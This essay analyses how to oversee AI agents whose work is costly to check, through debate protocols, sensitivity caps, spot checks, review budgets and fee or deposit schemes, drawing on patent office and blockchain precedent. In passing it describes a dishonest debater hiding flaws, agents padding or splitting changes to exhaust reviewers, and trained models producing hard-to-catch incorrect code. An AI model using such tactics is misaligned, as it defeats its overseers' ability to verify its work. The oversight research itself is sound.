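The two debaters also need similar knowledge. A commenter on the 2025 post asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters can use the same methods of reasoning, as two copies of one model could. A stronger or very different Alice might steer the debate in ways Bob could not counter.

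### Barnes's objection

In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it should not greatly change anyone's view of the obfuscated arguments problem. She said the new protocol does not solve the examples from the 2020 debates, where the difficulty was how to accept a long, true argument that looks like an obfuscated one. A judge could always have avoided being fooled by refusing to believe either kind of argument.

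The proofs support Barnes on this point. The stability requirement excludes arguments in which every step has to be right, and the honest physics arguments were largely of that kind. She acknowledged that the debaters might have found more stable arguments if they had looked harder for independent lines of evidence.

Irving agreed with her. The 2025 post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments, and says stability is needed for usefulness, not safety. Barnes called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. The corrected version keeps that title, but its abstract describes the problem as mitigated under certain assumptions.

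Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first is that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for whatever they know. There are probably exceptions. For example, a model might learn to translate a language by spotting patterns in a lot of text, without having any short argument that a particular translation is right.

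The other possible solution is a protocol that lets the judge determine whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there were one. A mathematician who finds no error in a familiar kind of proof has some reason to trust it, but failing to guess a factor of RSA-2048 is no reason to think it is prime. If the judge could tell these cases apart, debate could support some long and fragile arguments. Neither prover-estimator debate nor the protocols that followed it in 2026 let the judge do this.

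Experiments could test the first hope. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, suggested asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different, valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It is unclear what independent evidence could support such an argument, which makes the question a good test of how often stable arguments exist. Irving thought that the experiments since 2020 had generally been too weak to detect the problem, so it is little reassurance that they have not found it.

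### A critic who can object to fragility

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob no longer estimates probabilities. He can win by showing that Alice's argument depends too much on a few of its subclaims. Otherwise, he picks one of the argument's subclaims at random to examine.

In their example, a research agent says a statistical assumption is justified because most of the correct papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a 1/4 chance of catching a false statement.

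Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single error would overturn the majority, so a random pick might have only a 1/50 chance of finding it. To be certain, Bob would have to check all 50.

The sensitivity of a split, ρ, measures this difference. Many combinations of wrong answers would overturn Alice's claim. Bob sets his probability of picking each subclaim to maximize his chance of picking a wrong answer in the worst of these combinations. Sensitivity is one divided by that chance. It is about 4 for 66 papers and exactly 50 for 50 papers. Complexity theorists call it fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to the corrected stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

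The protocol sets a cap on ρ in advance and works as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and gives an answer for each. The answers must imply her claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it exceeds the cap, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using the probabilities from the calculation, and Alice has to defend it in the same way.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if the judgment matches her answer.

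Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but he doesn't need to know which answer is false, so Alice gains nothing by making each subclaim hard for him to judge. If she starts with a false claim, every split must contain enough false answers to give him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one. Over d rounds, his chance of picking a false answer every time is at least 1/ρ^d.

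This guarantee applies to each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate is sound only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they have not tested it.

### What the cap costs

Each run catches a lie with a chance of at least 1/ρ^d, so the number of runs needed to catch it grows in proportion to ρ^d. The table assumes five rounds, 99 subclaims in each split, and a claim that needs a majority of them. The last two columns use the theorem's minimum chance of detection, so a particular lie might take fewer runs to catch.

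| Cap on sensitivity (ρ) | Fewest supporting papers Alice can rely on | ρ^5 | Runs for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 of 99 | 32 | 95 |
| 4 | 66 of 99 | 1,024 | about 3,070 |
| 8 | 56 of 99 | 32,768 | about 98,200 |
| 50 | 50 of 99 | 312.5 million | about 936 million |

Checking everything would mean judging about 9.5 billion final claims, so a cap of 4 or 8 saves a great deal of work. But raising the cap from 4 to 8 multiplies the work by 32, and Alice gains only the ability to rely on a majority of 56 to 65 papers.

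Suppose a person judges the last subclaim of every run and takes a minute each time. With a cap of 4, checking a single claim would take 3,070 runs and 51 hours, roughly the whole weekly budget of the software team in the earlier example. With a cap of 8, it would take the team almost 33 weeks.

As in doubly-efficient debate, Bob could save reviewer time by predicting people's judgments and showing a person only a subclaim he expects them to reject, but this would take more computation.

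An organisation that only wants to deter lies could run the debate once and impose a large penalty if Alice loses. By the deterrence threshold formula, if a lie has a 1/1,024 chance of being detected, the penalty must be at least 1,023 times the gain from lying. In theory, this penalty doesn't harm an honest Alice, because she never loses if her argument stays within the cap.

Real judges, however, make mistakes. If people misjudge one final subclaim in 100, an honest Alice would lose about ten of 1,024 runs, while a well-hidden lie might add only one more loss. Most losses would come from the judges' mistakes, and it would take many more runs to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one. Asking several people about each final subclaim would reduce random mistakes but not the ones they share. In the 2025 discussion, Irving called systematic bias in human judgment "a big issue", because it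 can make even checking the whole argument unsafe.

### Could a better protocol cost less?

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better under their assumptions. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any method of checking it, there is another possible set of human judgments that differs from the original in a few places and reverses the conclusion. A checker who asks m questions has at most an m/ρ^d chance of noticing the difference.

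The checker therefore needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions to reach the right verdict at least 90% of the time in both cases, which is about 820 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. The bound applies even if Bob is honest, sees the entire argument from the start and can question Alice as much as he likes.

The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so the only way to learn a judgment is to ask for it. It also allows the answer to any one question to change without affecting the others. Real judgments are more closely related. A reviewer who knows that a library mishandles time zones can predict errors in every function that uses it and search those functions first. The bound does not show that a critic with this kind of knowledge needs as many questions.

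A protocol that beat the bound would have to use such knowledge. In classical complexity theory, a checker can achieve much more with the full description of a computation than with only its outputs. Li and colleagues doubt that this approach can work for human judgment, since it would be like reading the code that produces a person's opinions. They leave open whether a weaker assumption might help, or whether Bob could exploit Alice's limited computing power.

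### Spot checks with a single system

In the single-prover protocols that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, a computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human judgments in it are wrong.

Their most economical protocol for such computations works like this:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question it would put to a person, with the answers.
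2. It sends the verifier a short code calculated from the list. The prover cannot feasibly change an entry later without the verifier noticing.
3. It gives a cryptographic proof that the listed answers lead to the stated conclusion.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and people check whether those answers are right.

If at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, robustness ensures the conclusion still holds. If more are wrong, the chance that every sampled answer is right is at most about 13.5%. Doubling the sample lowers that to under 2%.

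For a computation that can tolerate 1% wrong answers, the basic sample is 200 judgments, whether the full list has 10,000 entries or a million. The prover gains nothing from making the list longer if the tolerated fraction stays the same. But the prover has to do all of the work, and both sides must agree on an exact description of the computation beforehand. In the October debate protocol, by contrast, Alice can work out her argument as she goes and expand only the parts Bob picks.

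Bob's weighted sampling can also be more efficient within one step. In the example with 66 supporting papers, at least 17 of the 99 answers must be wrong to overturn the majority. A judge who sampled one answer from all 99 might have only a 17% chance of finding a wrong one. Bob raises that chance to 26% by sampling only from the 66.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, studied computations that repeatedly consult a random oracle, an idealised source whose answers follow no pattern. They proved that for some of these computations, the number of oracle answers the verifier must look up grows in proportion to the number of steps. The result holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds and a cheating prover has limited computing power.

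Suppose one answer in a million is false, and that is enough to reverse the conclusion. A verifier who looks up 1,000 answers at random has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding it. The verifier can't work out which answer is false from the others, and can't trust the prover to point it out.

An answer source with enough mathematical structure avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues give a second protocol for sources that follow a polynomial of limited degree, where one lookup is enough even for a fragile computation. A false answer creates discrepancies at almost every point, so the verifier is very likely to see one when checking a random point. Chen and colleagues suggest that databases could be converted into this form, but there is no reason to think that human judgment has this structure.

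### True arguments that fail the test

Prover-estimator debate, the October protocol and the single-prover proofs all limit the checking required by not accepting arguments that are too sensitive, so each fails to support some true conclusions. For example, with a cap of 4, an honest Alice cannot show that the literature supports an assumption if only 60 of the 99 papers do, although 60 is a clear majority.

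A cap is easiest to defend when the steps are matters of opinion. As Li and colleagues argue, people should be suspicious of a conclusion that rests on many uncertain judgments and would change if one of those judgments changed. For much the same reason, researchers who combine the results of many studies often repeat the analysis, leaving out a different study each time.

It is harder to defend when every part has to be right. A pull request is secure only if none of its functions contains a security hole. If it has 99 functions, and the argument for its security is that each one is secure, the sensitivity is 99. The honest proof in the RSA-2048 example has the same form, since one false lemma could invalidate it. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a proof-checking program can check every step with little computation, so no spot check is needed. Most software and most research do not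 come with such a proof.

Whether it is safe to reject an argument also depends on what happens if it is rejected. If an agent wants permission to release a product and cannot make a robust case, the organisation can wait. But if the agent is warning, through a long chain of reasoning, that a product already in use is dangerous, a judge who rejects the warning because it is delicate leaves people exposed to any danger it correctly identified. On some questions neither "yes" nor "no" will have a robust argument, and the protocol gives the overseer no guidance.

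An honest system can sometimes make its argument more robust by adding evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, though they leave open which realistic tasks can meet their condition. Repetition helps against occasional human mistakes but does much less against a lie concentrated in one place. If an argument has 99 essential steps, one false answer in 99 is enough to ruin it. With three people judging each step by majority vote, two false answers in 297 are enough, which is an even smaller share.

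Evidence lowers sensitivity when it would go wrong in many places if the conclusion were false. Ninety-nine separate studies of one question can have this property, and so can a large set of tests for a function that is broken on most inputs.

The evidence also has to be independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument can be made stable if each human judgment in it has enough independent support, but this result uses the conditional form of stability, which leaves out errors that occur together. They warn that the protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent. If one model wrote both the code and all of its tests, the tests may share the code's mistakes, and a vote among them would make a false conclusion look well supported.

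An overseer can still give a rejected argument a full check, but an agent could then use up the review budget by submitting delicate arguments. Suppose the software team receives 100 changes a week and has 50 hours to review them. A spot check takes 15 minutes, and a change whose argument exceeds the cap needs a full hour. If 20 changes exceed the cap, the team needs 40 hours. If 40 do, it needs 55 hours, even though the agent has submitted the same number of changes. Refusing those changes would protect the budget, but the team would lose any good work among them.

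## Should submitters pay for work that is costly to check?

Charging submitters for checking their work protects a review budget only to the extent that the fee reflects the work each check takes. Blockchains come close to this because a computer can count every step a program runs. Patent offices have to base fees on what they can count on paper, such as claims and pages, and applicants have changed how they draft applications in response. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the fee has to be either a penalty in training or a charge to whoever runs it.

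Instead of charging a fee, an institution can cap how much each person submits, return work that a reviewer cannot confirm in a fixed time, or take a deposit that the submitter loses if someone proves the work wrong.

### Why extra reviewers buy so little time

Naito bases the case for limiting submissions on a calculation about growth. Suppose the load, V × L, is W hours a week today and grows by a share g every year, while the review budget B stays level. The load reaches the budget after t years, when W(1 + g)^t = B. Solving for t gives

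t = ln(B/W) / ln(1 + g)

Doubling the budget B adds ln 2 / ln(1 + g) to that time. At 30% growth this is 0.693/0.262, or 2.6 years. A team that uses half its budget today would run out in 2.6 years, or in 5.3 years if it doubled the budget now. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load would add only 11.4 years. Slower growth helps more, because at 15% instead of 30% the load takes almost twice as long to reach any given budget.

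Steady hiring helps slightly. If the same team adds 15% of its original hours every year, it runs out of hours after 4.7 years instead of 2.6. To keep up permanently, the budget has to grow by at least the same percentage as the load.

The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows whether load will keep growing at 30%. Naito concedes that the increases of 24% to 89% among researchers who adopted language models are one-time jumps, and that converting them to annual rates requires guessing how fast adoption spreads.

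Automated review capacity might also grow as fast as the amount of work to review. Naito replies that where a person is accountable for the result, someone has to verify the automated reviewer too. That doesn't have to take more time as volume rises, since about 400 random checks estimate an error rate to within five percentage points whether there are ten thousand items or a million. But measuring the error rate doesn't remove the errors. If the automated reviewer misses one serious flaw in every hundred changes, the number of missed flaws will grow in proportion to the number of changes.

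### A score, a toll and a cap on hours

Naito's Flow-by-Flow design limits how many submissions reach reviewers, and does so without anyone judging their quality. A human who screened submissions for quality would use up the hours the design is meant to save, and an AI system that did so could make mistakes or be fooled.

A program instead counts simple features. In a patent application these are the claims (the numbered statements of what the patent would protect), the length of the specification (the technical description) and the cited references. It divides each count by the median for the field to get x₁, x₂ and x₃, and combines them into a score:

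S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × max(1, x₃)^w₃

The weights, w, reflect how strongly each feature affects review time. If every weight is 1, an application with twice the median number of claims, twice the median length and half the median number of references scores 4. The floor of 1 stops the short reference list from halving the score. Without the floor, an applicant with ten times the median number of claims could score 0.4 by keeping the length and number of references at a fifth of the median, while an application at the median on all three features would score 1.

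Naito multiplies the features because an examiner compares each claim with each cited document, so doubling both roughly quadruples the comparisons. The medians come from a fixed period, ideally one before generative AI, so that a general rise in length doesn't make long applications look normal. Nobody has tested the combined score against actual review times.

Each verified person has an allowance of submissions. Work that is within the allowance and below a threshold score joins the review queue directly, and anything else has to pass an extra step. Naito sets four conditions for that step:

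- It must not involve judging the content.
- It must not take more of the reviewers' time as more submissions use it.
- It must cost a verified person time, not money.
- It must impose that cost separately for every submission.

A supervised wait would meet all four conditions. A submission at the threshold might require two hours of waiting, and one that scores eight times as high would require sixteen. Naito offers the wait only to prove that the conditions can be met together, and does not recommend it.

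The remaining part is a cap on reviewers' hours, say 100 a week, with unfinished work carried over. The cap holds even if the score is badly wrong, because a submission that takes longer than expected delays the next review instead of shortening it.

A fixed review budget doesn't keep the queue short. If reviewers have 100 hours a week and work needing 120 arrives, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week, and after a year a new submission waits more than ten weeks. If the load instead starts at 100 hours a week and grows by 30% a year, after ten years reviewers can take on only about 7% of what arrives. The institution then has to make entry harder, set quotas, hold a lottery or let the queue grow.

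Patent offices already manage queues of this kind. The US Patent and Trademark Office's backlog of unexamined applications fell from 837,928 in January 2025 to 776,995 in April 2026, and the office reports that it met its quality targets while reducing the backlog.

### Three more years, on assumed inputs

Naito simulated 100,000 possible futures to compare Flow-by-Flow with hiring alone. In each one, the number of submissions grew by 10% to 27% a year and the review time per submission by 10% to 40%. Under Flow-by-Flow, volume could double but then had to stay level. The score initially removed 50% to 95% of the load, but this effect faded to nothing over 5 to 50 years as applicants learned to get around it. Naito also assumed that running the system would slow the hiring of reviewers.

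In the median case, the load exceeded the budget in year 5 with hiring alone and in year 8 with Flow-by-Flow. The median gain was three years.

| Assumption | Flow-by-Flow lasts longer | Hiring alone lasts longer | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ranges | 91% | 2% | 3 years |
| Score removes 50% of load, fades over 5 years | 20% | 31% | none |
| Score removes 95% of load, fades over 50 years | 100% | 0% | 6 years |
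| Review time per submission never grows | 94.5% | 0% | at least 16 years |

(The remaining cases are ties.)

If the score's effect fades within about six years, Flow-by-Flow outlasts hiring in fewer than half of the simulated futures, however strong the effect is at first. Nobody has run the system, so the effect's strength and lifetime are guesses. Naito thinks applicants with AI might defeat the score within one or two years. The percentages follow from these assumptions and are not evidence that the design works.

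The limit on submissions performs better. If it takes no resources away from hiring, it never does worse than hiring alone, and where volume grows by 50% to 100% a year it lasts longer in about 80% of cases. But Naito expects submitters to pack more into each submission once they can't send more of them, and the simulation leaves this out. It assumes that review time per submission grows at the same rate with or without the limit, so it probably overstates the limit's benefit.

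Both approaches also only postpone the shortfall. By year 20, the budget leaves more than 90% of the demand uncovered in the median case under every strategy.

### What applicants did when claims cost more

Patent offices have charged for countable features for decades, so their records show how submitters respond. The European Patent Office (EPO) charged €45 for each claim after the tenth until April 2008, when it raised the fee to €200 and applied it only to claims after the fifteenth, according to the law firm Hoffmann Eitle (2008). A year later, it set a fee of €500 for each claim above 50, according to another firm, Ladas & Parry.

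| Claims in the application | Before April 2008 | From April 2008 | From April 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | €90 | €0 | €0 |
| 20 | €450 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| 50 | €1,800 | €7,000 | €7,000 |
| 80 | €3,150 | €13,000 | €22,000 |

Applicants with 11 to 16 claims paid less than before, and those with 17 or more paid more. Harhoff (2016) found in *Patent Quality and Examination in Europe* that the number of claims in patents granted by the EPO began to fall in 2008. The claims sections also became shorter, while independent claims (those that don't refer to an earlier claim) became longer.

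Naito cites a 2025 working paper by Lefebre, Debackere and Willekens, which found that applicants kept the same breadth of protection with fewer claims by reducing the "depth" of their claims. Harhoff's finding of longer claims seems to conflict with this, because a longer independent claim usually lists more conditions that a product must meet before it infringes, which would make the protection narrower. Harhoff presumes that the longer claims were more specific. Both findings could be true if applicants narrowed individual claims but the full set still covered as much.

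Dropping claims probably saved examiners time, which is what matters for a review budget. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 European applications in which those with more claims took longer to examine. But patent advisers also recommend merging several claims into one that lists alternatives, which lowers the fee even though the examiner still has to search for every alternative.

The US also charges applicants extra for each claim beyond 20, but it charges for length only when an application exceeds 100 sheets, which few do. *Twenty and Done* (2026), a post on the patent law blog Patently-O, reports that the share of US patents with exactly 20 claims rose from 6% in 2005 to 28% in 2025. The fee for each extra claim doubled to $200 in January 2025, too late to explain most of that rise, though earlier increases had already made it expensive to exceed 20 claims.

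Specifications kept growing over the same period. In *The Expanding Patent Document*, Crouch (2026) studied 7.6 million published applications and found that the average specification grew from about 7,600 words in 2005 to over 13,000 by early 2025, while the average number of claims fell. The growth was smooth, although Crouch had expected a jump after 2014, when a Supreme Court ruling made software patents harder to obtain and gave lawyers a reason to add technical detail. Crouch attributes the persistent growth to the fee schedule, which discourages extra claims but leaves length almost free.

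This doesn't show that the claim fees made specifications longer. Specifications averaged about 3,500 words in the early 1980s, and until 2005 they grew alongside the number of claims. The fees may have stopped growth in the number of claims without affecting the length of specifications. The result for an examiner is much the same either way, because charging for one feature doesn't limit growth in the others.

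The European Patent Office (EPO) charges for long applications. Mondaq's *Don't Be an April Fool* explains that in 2009 the office began to collect this fee at filing instead of at grant. The fee was €12 for each page beyond 35, so 50 extra pages cost €600, as much as three extra claims.

### A fee that pays for the check

A fee can protect a review budget even if it deters nobody, because the institution can spend the money on reviewers. The USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) sets fees to recover the full estimated cost of patent operations. If the software team charged $50 for each half-hour check and could hire reviewers at $100 an hour, the budget would no longer be fixed, and the fees would pay for every check even if the number of changes doubled.

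This avoids Naito's growth result only if the team can find and train reviewers as fast as submissions grow, and only if the fee matches L. If a change looks like it needs half an hour of review but takes an hour, the fee brings in $50 and the review costs $100. A fee based on visible features therefore covers the cost of volume and some kinds of complexity, but not the cost of obfuscation.

Many real fees only roughly match the cost of checking. Since January 2025 the USPTO has charged applicants who cite more than 50 earlier documents. Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Establishes New Fees for More Than Fifty Cumulative IDS References* lists the fees as $200 for 51 to 100 documents, $500 for 101 to 200 and $800 for more than 200. The 51st document therefore costs $200, and the next 49 cost nothing. An applicant who cites 1,000 documents pays 80 cents for each one, far less than it would cost an examiner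 to read it.

### The American limit that never took effect

In August 2007 the USPTO tried to limit the number of claims in a patent application with a cap instead of a price. Applicants could have filed up to five independent claims and 25 claims in total without doing anything extra. Those who wanted more would have had to search for earlier inventions themselves and explain why each claim was still patentable, which would have moved part of the examiner's work to the applicant.

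The rule also limited second attempts. An applicant had an automatic right to file two continuations (follow-up applications that keep the original filing date) and one request for continued examination, according to Amster, Rothstein & Ebenstein's *Tafas v. Doll Round IV*.

A federal court blocked the rule on 31 October 2007, the day before it was due to start (Noonan, 2009), and made the block permanent in April 2008. On appeal, a panel held that the office had the power to regulate its own procedure but that the limit on continuations conflicted with the Patent Act. The full appeals court set that decision aside to rehear the case, but the office withdrew the whole rule before the court could decide.

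The USPTO's withdrawal notice, *Changes to Practice for Continued Examination Filings* (2009), says the rule addressed delay and quality in ways that were "objectionable to a large segment of the patent user community". Because the rule never took effect, its failure doesn't show whether a cap on claims would have saved examiners' time. It does show that those who benefit from submitting freely may be able to stop a cap. A company that limits its own AI agents faces no such lawsuit, though its developers may object for similar reasons if their managers judge them by output.

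The office later turned to fees. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) says the 2025 fees are aimed partly at practices that burden examiners, including excess claims, long reference lists and repeated requests for examination.

### Returning work that a reviewer cannot confirm

Another way to shift the burden to submitters is to fix the time for each check and reject whatever the reviewer cannot confirm within it. US patent law does the opposite, since an examiner who can't state a reason for refusal has to grant the patent. An applicant can therefore gain from an application that is slow to check, which would fail under rejection by default. The cap on sensitivity in debate protocols applies a version of rejection by default to arguments.

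Suppose the software team receives 200 changes a week and allows 15 minutes to review each, which uses all 50 of its review hours. If an agent pads a change until it needs an hour of review, the team returns the change unmerged. Padding no longer uses up extra reviewer time or gets flawed work through, and the agent's operator has a reason to prevent it.

The rule should require evidence that the work is correct, because a reviewer's lack of doubt doesn't reliably show that it is. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, reviewers approved nearly half of the incorrect programs from the trained model, so many of them evidently didn't doubt the programs enough to reject them. A team could require the reviewer to name the test or line of reasoning that establishes each important property of the change, and count any approval without this as a rejection. Writing it down would take some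 of the 15 minutes.

Resubmission can undo the benefit. If a reviewer wrongly approves a flawed change 10% of the time, an agent that resubmits it unchanged after each rejection has a 52% chance of approval within seven attempts. The team would need to limit attempts or send the change to the same reviewer with the earlier objections attached. Patent offices have struggled with this too. Harhoff found that the European Patent Office could not stem divisional applications, which split off part of an earlier application and can keep a case alive for years.

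Rejection by default does the most harm to good work that takes long to check. The team could reduce this harm by reserving 10 of its 50 hours for ten one-hour reviews, which would leave 40 hours for 160 short ones. The operator would have to decide which ten changes deserve the longer reviews and have no reason to use one on a padded change.

### Computation limits and deposits on blockchains

Blockchains have to withstand opponents who try to exhaust the checker. On Ethereum, one of the largest, thousands of computers each rerun every transaction, and a transaction can start a program. Without a limit on computation, anyone could occupy the whole network with an endless loop.

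Ethereum therefore gives each instruction a price in units called gas. The sender sets a maximum amount of gas and pays for what the program uses. If the program reaches the maximum, the network stops it and cancels its effects, but the sender still pays. A separate limit caps the total gas in each block, the batch of transactions that the computers process together. In the terms used for human review, gas measures L, and the block limit keeps V × L within B.

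Even when submitters pay, the price has to match the work of checking what they submit. In 2016 attackers filled Ethereum's blocks with an instruction that cost only 20 gas but made every computer on the network read from its disk, which slowed the network badly. The developers raised the price to 700 gas.

In 2015 Loi Luu and colleagues identified another weakness, the verifier's dilemma. Operators earned rewards for adding blocks but nothing for checking other people's transactions, and an operator who stopped to check a slow transaction fell behind rivals who did not. Each operator did best by skipping the check, so a false result could pass even though the network had plenty of computing power. Luu and colleagues proposed limiting the checking in each block so that operators would gain almost nothing by skipping it.

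Other systems use deposits and avoid rerunning everything. On Arbitrum, which runs on top of Ethereum, someone posts the result of a long computation with a deposit, and a challenger also posts one. The two sides repeatedly split the computation to narrow their disagreement, much like the debaters who counted primes, until Ethereum can settle it by running a single step. The side that is wrong loses its deposit.

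A deposit makes it expensive to waste the checker's time. If each dispute took a human reviewer an hour and the loser forfeited $500, an attacker would have to lose $25,000 a week to use up a weekly budget of 50 hours. Some attackers might pay that. Under an earlier Arbitrum protocol, someone willing to lose one deposit after another could keep delaying the final result. In 2024 its designers published a replacement that limits the total delay.

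Challengers also face the verifier's dilemma. Suppose rechecking a result costs $5 and a successful challenge earns $10,000. Checking pays only if at least one result in 2,000 is wrong, so the more the deposits deter errors, the less incentive anyone has to look for them. A 2017 proposal for Truebit, a related system, was to plant errors deliberately and pay large prizes for finding them, on the same principle as planting violations to keep an auditor honest.

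Deposits suit blockchains because a computer can decide the last step without error. Human judges make mistakes, and if they wrongly ruled against an honest submitter in 5% of challenges, a $500 deposit would cost that submitter $25 per challenge on average. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, more than two in five people chose the wrong statement after reading a debate. At that error rate, an honest submitter would lose more than $200 per challenge on average.

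### Honest work and unequal means

Length is often a sign of substance. Crouch found that 52% of US applications with the shortest specifications led to a patent, compared with 82% of those of the most common length, and that the rate fell again for the very longest. A charge on every word would therefore discourage useful description as well as padding. Naito's score avoids some of this because there is no charge up to the median. Naito also suggests recording how long each review took and crediting the submitter if it took much less time than the score implied.

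Charges can also discourage submitters from giving reviewers what they need. Borella and Rich (2024) object to the USPTO's fee for long reference lists for this reason. Lawyers have traditionally cited any document that might matter, because omitting an important one carries serious risks. A fee gives them a reason to omit doubtful ones, and the examiner may then miss the one that would have blocked the patent. For a coding agent, a limit on total lines could have the same effect if it counted tests and explanations. The team could exempt them, but the agent could then pad them.

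The same fee is also harder for poor submitters to pay than for rich ones. Congress and the USPTO give the smallest applicants discounts, so an application with 50 claims costs them $1,200 in extra claim fees, compared with $6,000 for a large US company. The large company may still find its fee easier to pay. Naito therefore prefers requiring time instead of money, since everyone has the same number of hours. But a company can hire people to wait, while a person with a disability or a long journey may find waiting harder than paying.

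Neither kind of charge stops a valuable submission. If a submission is worth $10,000 to someone whose time costs $30 an hour, and the score doubles the wait, the basic waiting time would have to exceed 166 hours before they gave up. Charges mainly deter people who send many submissions of little value. They are therefore a reasonable defence for a preprint server that receives many machine-written papers, but they would do little to deter an agent with a single flawed change that would be very profitable to get through.

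### What a fee means for a model

Whoever runs the agent pays the fee, and can respond by submitting less, choosing a different model or telling the agent to keep its changes small. Current prices often have the opposite effect. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, point out that an agent paid per token (a word or part of a word) earns more by being wordy and by overthinking simple problems.

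One proposal is to pay the agent a share of the value of its output, from which it has to cover its own computing costs. The agent then profits from using extra tokens only if they raise its share by more than they cost. But the contract requires the buyer to observe the quality of the output, and checking it uses up the review budget. The contract also leaves out the buyer's cost of checking, so an agent would lose nothing by producing good work in a form that takes hours to confirm.

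During training, a developer could reduce the model's reward according to how long its work takes to check. Suppose a correct change earns 1 point and the developer subtracts 0.01 for each minute of checking. A change that takes 30 minutes to check earns 0.7, and the same change padded to take 60 minutes earns 0.4, so training favours the shorter version. But a correct change that truly needs two hours of checking earns −0.2, which is less than the model would get for doing nothing. The model would learn to avoid hard tasks, as Agarwal and colleagues' solver did when it could earn points by abstaining. Deducting points only for minutes beyond what a good reference solution needs would remove much of that problem, for tasks where the developer has such a solution.

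The developer also has to decide which reviewing time to count. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, training for approval made incorrect programs much harder to catch, but reviewers spent only 3% longer on each program, so a charge on recorded time would barely have risen. Such a charge could also reward an agent for work that looks finished, since reviewers stop early when they see nothing wrong. A better measure would be the time reviewers need to find a flaw that the developer has planted in the agent's work. Measuring this also takes reviewer time, but the developer needs to do it only for a sample of the work.

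Once a model is in use, an organisation can refuse work above a certain size. Refusal protects reviewers whether the model is scheming, badly trained or faced with a large task, and it works even if the model doesn't respond to incentives. Only the organisation loses anything when it refuses, because it goes without the work. The limit also has to apply to the combined size of all the changes for one task, or the model could split a large change into ten small ones.

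If the developer later trains the model on which changes were accepted, refusals will act as a penalty in training. The model may then learn to stay just below the limit, as patent lawyers have learned to stop at 20 claims, and any remaining difficulty in checking its work would shift to things the limit does not count.
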